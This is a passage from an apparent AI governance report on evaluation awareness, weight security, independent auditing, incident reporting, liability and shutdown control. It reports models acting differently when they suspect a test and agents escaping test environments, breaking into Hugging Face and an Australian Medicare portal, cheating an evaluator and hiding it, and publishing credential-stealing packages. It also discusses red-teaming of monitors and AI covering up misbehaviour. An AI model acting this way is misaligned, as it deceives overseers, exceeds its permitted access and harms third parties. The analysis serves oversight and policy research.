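The arithmetic above also holds only if a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 reported that the model mentioned being evaluated in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. The paper also discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on training models not to scheme, or pursue goals covertly. The training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the test.

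*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of how safely models control robots, gives a more mixed picture. On hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible, the reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of closed-loop episodes, where the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others.

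If a fifth of that model's episodes were suspicious, the distortion would be small, with a measured rate of unsafe behaviour of 36% instead of 39%. Suspicion may not cause the gap, since a task that looks more obviously dangerous could prompt both suspicion and caution. *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes, and in one episode it did not help. The model wrote that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the correct response might be to refuse, but it poured because it guessed that the evaluation called for it to do so.

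These figures count only cases where a model wrote that it suspected a test. *SayDo* found no such cases in the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's models showed their reasoning too rarely for a firm conclusion. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, which may be why the share of transcripts that mention a test is far below the nearly 80% accuracy in recognising tests that Rost cites. A small average effect also does not rule out a model that behaves badly only on the rare occasions when it could do great damage unobserved.

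A safety case therefore has to limit its claims to what the evidence supports. A developer can claim that a model did not deceive its users in conditions that it may have recognised as a test, but not that it never deceives them. *The Evaluation Differential* argues that such restrictions are necessary whatever causes a model to behave differently in tests and in real use, so nobody has to settle whether models are aware in any deeper sense. A larger safety margin helps only if testers have some idea of how large the difference could be. Developers can do better by relying more on evidence that does not depend on a model's good behaviour, such as proof that an agent has no connection to the internet. Monitoring in real use also helps, but only after release.

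### Security as a separate condition

Most safety cases would also assume that the model stays on the developer's servers. A thief who copies the weights avoids the developer's filters, customer checks and monitoring. The thief can generally remove the model's trained refusals as well, as Keep The Future Human points out about models that anyone can download. A model could therefore pass every safety test and still lead to disaster if its weights were stolen. The risk of theft begins when training ends, which may be months before release.

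Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure can't be used for deliberate attacks, because it concerns failures and errors, and the FAA's definition of external events excludes sabotage. If two independent parts each fail once in 10,000 hours, multiplying the probabilities shows that both will rarely fail in the same hour. That calculation is wrong for an attacker, who looks for the weak point in each barrier and exploits them together.

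Security standards are therefore usually graded by the attacker they have to stop. A low grade might keep out amateurs using known tools. A higher one would have to stop organised criminals and dishonest employees, and the highest would have to stop an intelligence service prepared to spend years and recruit insiders. Each higher grade costs more, slows down the company's own researchers, and can make it harder to give outsiders access. It makes sense to link the grade to the model's capabilities, as Anthropic and OpenAI do by attaching security standards to their capability thresholds.

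Outsiders have little way of knowing which attackers a developer could withstand, since even California's disclosure law lets companies redact the details of their security. Amodei wants the law to require strong security standards, along with regular simulated attacks and cooperation with the government against major threats. The call for cooperation suggests that he does not expect companies to hold off the most capable states alone. The law would still need to define "strong", most naturally by naming the class of attacker a developer must withstand at each capability threshold.

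Developers also have to keep AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers, inside their test environments. An agent that got out during testing could damage real systems before anyone had decided whether it was safe to release. The FAA's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic is a sensible minimum, so one badly configured connection or forgotten password should not be enough to let an agent out. ONR asks for several independent barriers, each able to compensate if another fails. For an agent, these could include a network with no outside connection, credentials that work nowhere else, and monitoring that the agent cannot alter. But a capable agent may search for a way past each barrier, as a human attacker would, so developers need to test the barriers against deliberate attempts to escape.

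### The case for resilience

All of these measures try to stop harm at the developer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think this is too narrow. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. Resilience is the ability of hospitals, banks, software firms and governments to withstand an attack or recover from it, for example by fixing vulnerable software quickly or keeping medical supplies in reserve.

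Kapoor and colleagues base their argument on the expectation that highly capable models will remain widely available. If so, holding back one company's model only delays criminals from getting an equivalent one, and society is no safer if it uses the delay badly. The researchers accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to strategies that rely mainly on making models behave well and keeping them from people who would misuse them.

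This is less of an alternative to a risk threshold than it may seem, because preparedness lowers the risk from a given capability. If vaccines and early warning cut the death toll in the example above from a million to 100,000, expected deaths would fall from 100 a year to 10 without any change to the model. A capability threshold that ignored such defences could be stricter than necessary.

The main reply is that some harms leave no time to adapt. A new pathogen could spread around the world before anyone had made a vaccine, and nobody can recall stolen model weights. The World Internet Conference therefore matches the response to the type of harm. It recommends monitoring and early adjustment for effects that build up slowly, as in employment or education. For effects that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for tests of dangerous capabilities and thresholds before deployment,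 along with the means to take over, roll back or shut down a system. It concedes that the conditions that would trigger such a catastrophe are still poorly understood.

The reply is an argument against waiting for harm and then adapting, but Kapoor and colleagues can answer that societies can build resilience beforehand. That depends on how long only a few developers have a dangerous capability, and whether defenders can prepare before it becomes widely available. Software firms may be able to fix many vulnerabilities in a few months if they get early access to a model that finds them, but building vaccine factories and improving ventilation in public buildings takes years. The longer defences take to build, the more societies rely on the developers' safeguards and the security of the model weights in the meantime.

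## Independent checking

In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, also read the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

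In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public statement was accurate, but only someone with the private version could see how little margin it left.

An independent checker can look for what a developer left out of its published report, so checking can reveal more than disclosure alone. Checkers also catch ordinary mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, it found that the company had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

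Developers also cannot disclose what they have not noticed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three similar incidents, and later a fourth (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). Anthropic already had the evidence in its files but had not looked for it until OpenAI disclosed its incident.

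### Independence, access and scope

How much a check is worth depends on the checker's independence, its access and the scope of its work.

A checker's independence depends on who chooses it, pays it and can dismiss it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for a checker that the company neither pays nor directs, even if the checker works inside the company's building.

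At minimum, a checker has the same **access** as any customer and can type prompts and read the answers. A checker may also get the model's unedited reasoning, its weights, its training records, the logs of the systems that monitor it, and conversations with staff. Outputs alone can show that a model cheated in a test, but the checker needs the training records to find out whether training rewarded cheating.

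The **scope** of a check can be one finished model or a whole company. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally for months beforehand, and the model could, for example, tamper with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on procedures, such as whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs. Apollo, a British evaluation organisation, wants to do this wider work itself and so has an interest in the conclusion. But OpenAI's agents escaped during internal training and testing, which no examination of a finished model could have caught in time.

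### An experiment with polluting factories

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from outside AI. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to submit a yearly environmental audit from a firm that the factory hires and pays. The state recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Despite these safeguards, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when an honest one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

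Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to try something else. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups and left one group under the old system. For the other group they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
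- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new system cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from picking more honest firms.

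Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings vary, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. But the share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They probably did so because they faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. When the regulator's inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power less than 10% of the time. For plants more than ten times over the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time.

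Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus may have mattered, since auditors reported markedly higher pollution as soon as it began. The researchers also argue that the changes support one another. Without repeat visits, auditors could take the higher fee and still report falsely, and without random assignment, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business. The trial lasted only two years, and the effect might fade if auditors began to collude with the people rechecking them. The regulator was convinced enough to include random allocation, fixed fees and rechecks in its revised scheme of January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

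### What carries over to AI

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor, and they believe the same conflict of interest exists in all of these markets. Certification and compulsory rotation are common remedies, but they may not be enough. Gujarat already had both when more than a quarter of its audits were false.

Spot checks should carry over too, because a small team can deter a lot of dishonesty. If an auditor falsified readings at ten plants, and each plant had an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, the chance of at least one repeat visit would be

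1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

A second AI evaluator could likewise repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests. It would have an advantage over the engineering colleges because a stored copy of a model, unlike a factory's waste water, stays the same between visits.

AI evaluators mainly lack a right answer to compare their results with. Two laboratories that sample the same pipe should get similar numbers, but no instrument measures whether a model would try to undermine human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that this question has no settled methods, and that developers rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. There would therefore be little basis for awarding an accuracy bonus, and two evaluators who agreed might share a blind spot.

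AI also has fewer auditors to assign. In the first year of the Gujarat trial, 42 firms audited the plants, whereas only a few organisations have the skills to examine a frontier AI developer. Each one given inside access becomes a target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

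A Gujarat-style scheme would therefore best suit the factual parts of an AI audit. A second checker could settle whether a company ran the tests it listed, kept its monitoring switched on and counted its survey answers correctly.

### Who checks frontier developers now

Government institutes avoid the problem of payment because taxpayers fund them. Their weak point is access, which Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, cannot demand. Testing can also do harm, so the examiner's test environment needs checking too. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that one of the incidents Anthropic reported in July happened during a cybersecurity test by the institute, when Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

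Among private evaluators, METR has gone furthest in examining whole companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. METR staff have also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and, with a colleague from Redwood Research, three weeks attacking OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities both times.

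In September 2026, Amodei proposed to make such access permanent. He wrote that every frontier developer should give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they can verify that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He cited the example of bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee, and committed Anthropic to providing this access whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, soon made the same pledge.

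In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate the company. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. The details support him, since each organisation gets only what its project requires. METR will start with a single training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

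The terms of three of these arrangements differ as follows:

| | METR at four companies | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | February to March 2026 | From October 2026, ongoing | From November 2026, four months |
| Access | Internal models with unedited reasoning; non-public information | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
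| Scope | Risk from agents used inside the company | Models and safety practices | Whether models could covertly work against the developer, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Limits on publication | Companies could redact their own information, or withdraw without any announcement | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can reveal that it did so | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

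In all three, the developer chose to let the checker in, and no law obliged it to.

### Levels of assurance

Because these arrangements vary so much, the public learns very little from the word "audited". Miles Brundage and colleagues have therefore proposed a scale of assurance levels for frontier AI. It runs from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Accountants make a simpler distinction between a limited review, after which they report that they noticed nothing wrong, and a full audit, after which they state that in their opinion the accounts are sound.

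With a scale like this, a developer could not present a week of testing as permanent supervision. The scale would also show why expertise does not make up for poor access. If the developer selects the documents, even an excellent checker belongs near the bottom, because it cannot rule out that something is missing.

Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of auditing and verifying while the science is so young. METR was once equally cautious about its own role. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Assurance levels can accommodate this objection if people read them as grades of how thoroughly someone looked, since an audit at the highest level might still conclude that nobody knows whether a model is safe.

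### An auditor that needs its client

Given the evidence from Gujarat, it would be unwise to rely on an auditor's report when the developer picks the auditor, pays it and can replace it the next year, however honest the auditor's staff. The industry could still fund audits through a levy paid into a central pool, with a public body choosing the auditor, setting the fee and sending a second team to repeat part of the work.

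Removing the fee does not make an evaluator independent, because the evaluator still needs access that only developers can give. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but money cannot replace that access. METR acknowledges that this dependence affected its assessment of the four companies. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions.

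In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Some METR employees also have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

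METR's published work is better than this criticism suggests. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and Anthropic gave it more access in October. A developer that wants the public to believe its evaluators has a reason to tolerate some criticism. But METR agreed both times that the risk of catastrophe was low. The harder test will come when an evaluator tells a company that its most valuable model is too dangerous to use, since the company can still dismiss the evaluator.

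### Full access without the right to publish

METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

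Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could add to the risk METR was assessing. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement on the points where another expert might disagree. Cotra objects that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is hidden.

One solution is to give the public the conclusions and give the evidence to a government body with secure facilities. Bank supervisors also keep much of what they learn confidential, but they work for an authority that can give banks orders. A private evaluator has no such authority behind it, so if it cannot publish its findings, they help only the developer, which is free to ignore them.

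Some of the rights a checker needs would reveal few of a developer's secrets. A checker should always be able to publish its overall conclusion, say that the developer removed something, and explain how much the removal matters. It also needs the right to announce that a developer has withdrawn. METR's assessment of the four companies lacked this right, so readers could not know whether a fifth had left after seeing a draft it disliked.

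Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

### A model more capable than its examiners

Access is of little use to people who cannot understand what they find. Rost argues that this is true even of access to the model weights and complete training logs.

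The escape at OpenAI shows a milder version of the problem. Between May and July 2026, the agents got around network restrictions, passed messages between test runs that were supposed to be separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. They had better access than any outsider, and people could work out the explanation once somebody investigated, but nobody had looked thoroughly enough at the right time.

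Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish a lack of understanding from a lack of time. They want developers to publish how long each system takes to build and to check. Suppose a company produces a stronger model every two months, and its only evaluation team needs four months to assess each one. After a year, the team will have assessed at most three of the six models. More evaluators or a slower schedule would solve that problem, even if models remained hard to understand.

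When examiners cannot fully understand an AI system, they can focus on questions they can still answer, such as whether an agent could reach the internet and whether the logs are complete. They can also stage an attack on the monitoring system, as METR did at Anthropic and OpenAI. Because the testers stage the misbehaviour themselves, they know whether the monitor should have raised an alarm and can check its response against that answer, just as the repeat readings provided a correct answer in Gujarat.

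A very capable model might use methods no human tester would think of, or alter the logs. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and that developers should protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as any critical security system. Examiners can use other AI models to help, but then someone has to check those models too. Eventually an honest examiner may have to report that nobody can tell whether the model is safe. Whether the developer may then use the model depends on who bears the burden of proof.

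## Accountability: explaining decisions and bearing consequences

An evaluator's warning changes little if the developer doesn't have to answer for ignoring it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct and justify it. The forum can ask questions, dispute the answers and then pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

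The actor must be obliged to explain itself, so a company that does so only when it chooses is not accountable in this sense. Consequences must be possible, though they need not follow every time. They can be formal, like a fine or a veto, or informal, like a ruined career, and the forum can leave another body to impose them. Bovens argues that without possible consequences, an actor is merely providing information. Transparency alone also falls short, because publishing a document does not ensure that any particular body will examine it.

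### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

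OpenAI did not notify Australia's government of the Medicare breach until 83 days after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in parliament. The breach happened on June 19, Australian time, and OpenAI had recorded it internally by August 12, after searching billions of past agent runs. It then waited 29 days before emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

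According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI explained that it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only the 29 days. Counted from August 12, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 27, and the 72-hour deadline in the New York and Illinois laws would have fallen on August 15. The roughly eight weeks before August 12 were a failure of detection, which a deadline does not fix if it starts when the developer discovers the incident. The government caused the last nine days of delay.

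The email gave Australia information, but a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI directly, in Sydney on October 6. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon appeared for the company, which conceded that it had handled the incident badly. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Sam Altman did not attend. An official review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, judged the timing and method of disclosure inadequate.

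The consequences so far have mostly been embarrassment and the prospect of stricter law. On November 10, the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to report incidents quickly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This still met Bovens's definition of accountability, which counts bad publicity as a consequence. But it depended on parliament taking an interest and OpenAI wanting to restore its reputation.

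### Incidents that nobody has to report

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, finds a gap in the definition of "serious incident". Lawmakers originally wrote the Act for AI systems, which are products set up for particular uses. They added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared but did not adapt the definition.

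The definition covers four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An agent can break into a computer system without doing any of these. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, harm to property was the only one that plausibly applied, and the Act seems to use "property" to mean physical objects. On the known facts, the Medicare breach also fits poorly, since it caused no reported injury or physical damage.

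The Commission's guidelines fill part of the gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, has similar wording, but neither document binds a court. It is also unclear how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally and never sells in Europe.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI notes that the company has not said whether it reported the Australian breach.

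California has a similar problem, because most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident require death or injury. Even when an incident qualifies, the developer only has to report a few basic facts and a "short and plain" description. The state office that receives the report cannot demand a technical investigation or a follow-up under SB 53. Unless another agency uses its general investigative powers, the process stops at the first of Bovens's stages.

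Governor Newsom has ordered state agencies to recommend amendments. LawAI proposes that developers report observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. The state could then compel records and testimony, and developers would have to preserve the evidence for five years. A rule based on observable events is easier to apply than SB 53's test of whether a deception "materially increased" catastrophic risk. But models may get around minor controls constantly during testing, so the state would need a way to limit trivial reports. It could, for example, require immediate reports only when an agent reaches somebody else's systems, and accept periodic summaries of the rest.

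### When breaking the rules pays

In the standard economic account of deterrence, a company that cares only about money breaks a rule when

G > p × F,

where G is what it gains from the breach, p is the chance that it is caught and penalised, and F is the penalty.

California's SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act caps it at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company at SB 53's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 hours.

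Suppose a larger developer, with revenue of $10 billion a year, releases a model a month early in violation of its own safety framework. Assume that the extra month brings in $20 million in profit, and that the chance of a penalty is 50%. Both numbers are invented, as is the revenue, but $20 million is only about 2.4% of one month's revenue. The expected penalty under SB 53 is

0.5 × $1 million = $0.5 million,

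which is a fortieth of the gain. Even certain punishment would leave the company $19 million better off. If the attorney general proved four separate violations, the maximum would still be only $4 million. To deter the early release at these odds, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million.

A penalty tied to revenue comes much closer. The EU's AI Act lets regulators fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the imaginary developer, 3% is $300 million, so even a 1-in-15 chance of the full fine would cancel the gain. The chance of a fine also depends on how clear the rule is. The Act requires developers to reduce serious risks, but Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that neither the Act nor its guidance specifies by how much. That would make it harder for a regulator to prove that a company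 had done too little.

There is good reason to expect companies to behave better than the formula predicts, because it leaves out customers who might cancel contracts and employees who might resign, and many managers obey the law without making the calculation. But the factories in Gujarat behaved roughly as the formula predicts, and the plants most likely to be shut down cut pollution the most.

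Large penalties can also discourage developers from reporting incidents. A developer that finds an incident in its own logs can report it and accept a penalty R, or hide it and risk a larger penalty H. If p is the chance that a hidden incident comes out anyway, a developer that considers only the money will report when R < p × H. When p is 10%, the penalty for hiding the incident must be more than ten times the penalty for reporting it. Aviation uses a "safe harbor", which protects people from sanctions if they report incidents, and LawAI suggests that the EU could adopt a softer version for AI. A developer could still avoid the choice by not searching its logs, so LawAI also wants California to require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

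### Liability, executives and whistleblowers

Fines are only one way to impose consequences, and the options differ in what someone has to prove and whether they can work before anyone is hurt.

| Route | Who pays or is punished | What the accuser must prove | Can it apply before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory fine | Company | Breach of a specific rule | Yes |
| Damages for breaking a duty of care | Company | Carelessness, harm and a causal link | No |
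| Damages under strict liability | Company | Harm and a causal link | No |
| "Failure to prevent" offence, as suggested in Australia | Company | Harmful conduct by the model and a lack of reasonable precautions | Only if "harmful conduct" includes near misses |
| Personal liability | Executive | Usually knowledge or neglect | Yes, if the law punishes the breach itself |

Civil liability lets people who suffer harm sue for compensation. Its advantage over a capped fine is that the payment grows with the damage. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue for damages when a model caused or materially enabled a catastrophe. But compensation is a poor response to near misses. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor, so a claim for damages might have been worth little.

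Liability is also weaker for the largest harms, because no company can pay more than it has. A developer with $50 billion in assets that caused $500 billion in damage could cover only a tenth of it, and so would have too little reason to prevent such damage. Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. It can adapt as precautions improve, without a new statute each time, and following common practice is not always a defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tug owners responsible for losses in a storm because their boats lacked working weather radios, even though most tugs did not carry them. However, a developer cannot be sure in advance what a court will consider reasonable. Strict liability removes this question by making the developer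 pay for harm however careful it was, but this may discourage useful models.

Criminal law is harder to apply to an agent's actions because crimes such as hacking usually require intent. LawAI thinks American prosecutors have an arguable case under the federal computer-crime statute, but that courts would have to settle difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility. It wants Congress to cover developers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through AI agents. Australia's suggested offence would depend on whether the company took reasonable steps to prevent the harm, rather than on intent.

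All of these penalties can fall on shareholders while the executive who ordered an early release keeps their bonus. American financial law deals with this by making chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts. Since 2002, a wilfully false certification has carried up to 20 years in prison. An AI law could similarly require a named executive to certify that a developer had followed its safety framework. Certification works best for facts the executive can check, such as whether staff ran a required test. If it also covered judgements about how a model will behave, executives might refuse to sign, or might delegate the task to someone less powerful.

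Whistleblower protection raises the chance that a breach is detected, though it imposes no penalty for the breach itself. Raising that chance from 10% to 50% deters as much as multiplying the fine by five. SB 53's protection mainly covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but it may not protect those who report a dangerous practice that is legal.

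### Proving that a model caused harm

Causation was easy to establish in the Medicare case because OpenAI trained the agent, ran it and kept the records. It is much harder to establish when one company trains a model, a second fine-tunes it, a third connects it to tools and a criminal uses the result. The original developer may argue that the fine-tuning removed the model's safeguards, or that the criminal's deliberate act was the real cause. With an open-weight model, the developer may never have seen the altered copy, and the only logs may be on the criminal's computer. Rerunning the model may not settle the matter, since the same prompt can produce different answers.

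Even perfect records would not show what would have happened without the model. Suppose a type of attack succeeds 40% of the time without AI and 60% of the time with it. Of every 60 successful attacks, about 40 would have succeeded anyway, and the other third succeeded because of the model. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. If nothing distinguishes one attack from another, no case meets that test, and the developer pays nothing for the third of the damage that its model caused.

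Courts could instead award a third of the damages in each case, which would restore the incentive if anyone could estimate the fraction reliably. Legislators could also require each company in the chain to keep records and presume that a company without them was at fault. That would be fair to a business running a model on its own servers, but if the rule applied to every downloaded copy, it would effectively prohibit open-weight releases.

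### Asking a court to halt development

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The lawsuit avoids the problem of compensation by asking the court to prevent the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could one day destroy humanity.

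The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They allege five unlawful practices, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones.

If the case proceeds, the court could act as a forum in Bovens's full sense. It could make the companies produce documents, hear executives under oath and issue a binding order. The plaintiffs would have to show that they had themselves lost money or property, but not that a particular model had killed anyone. In 2023, the California Supreme Court ruled in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission.

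It will probably be harder to show that developing these models is unlawful or unfair. The executives' warnings are evidence that they foresaw the danger, but foreseeing a danger is not in itself illegal. The companies may respond that California's legislature considered these risks and chose disclosure. That is not a complete defence, because under the state's case law a statute protects a practice from such suits only if it permits the practice, not if it merely fails to prohibit it. A judge may still hesitate to stop an entire industry when the legislature has given no regulator the power to stop a single model. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, as of November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled on the claims.

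## The power to stop, correct and reverse

Courts are too slow to stop an AI system that is already doing damage, so someone closer to the system has to be able to intervene. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, much of the intrusion took place within 13 hours, according to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Rosenbacke and colleagues take control to mean that somebody can notice a serious problem, contest the decision, halt the system and undo what it did. That person must also have something at stake if they fail to act, and must intervene while they can still change the outcome. If a decision cannot be undone, they have to exercise control before it is made.

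Each part of this definition can fail while the others work. An outside evaluator such as METR can detect a problem and challenge a decision, but it cannot stop a model. A chief executive can stop a model, but may have more to lose by stopping it than by letting it run. An engineer who cuts off an agent cannot take back the data it has already copied to someone else's computer.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want evidence that the stop works. The company should show that someone has used it or tested it under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened. They warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops could mean that supervisors are alert or that the company's earlier safeguards are poor.

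### Ability, authority and willingness

Technical control is the ability to monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control means that particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use that ability. Shutting down a model requires both, because someone must be allowed to use the off switch and the shutdown order must reach the computers the model runs on.

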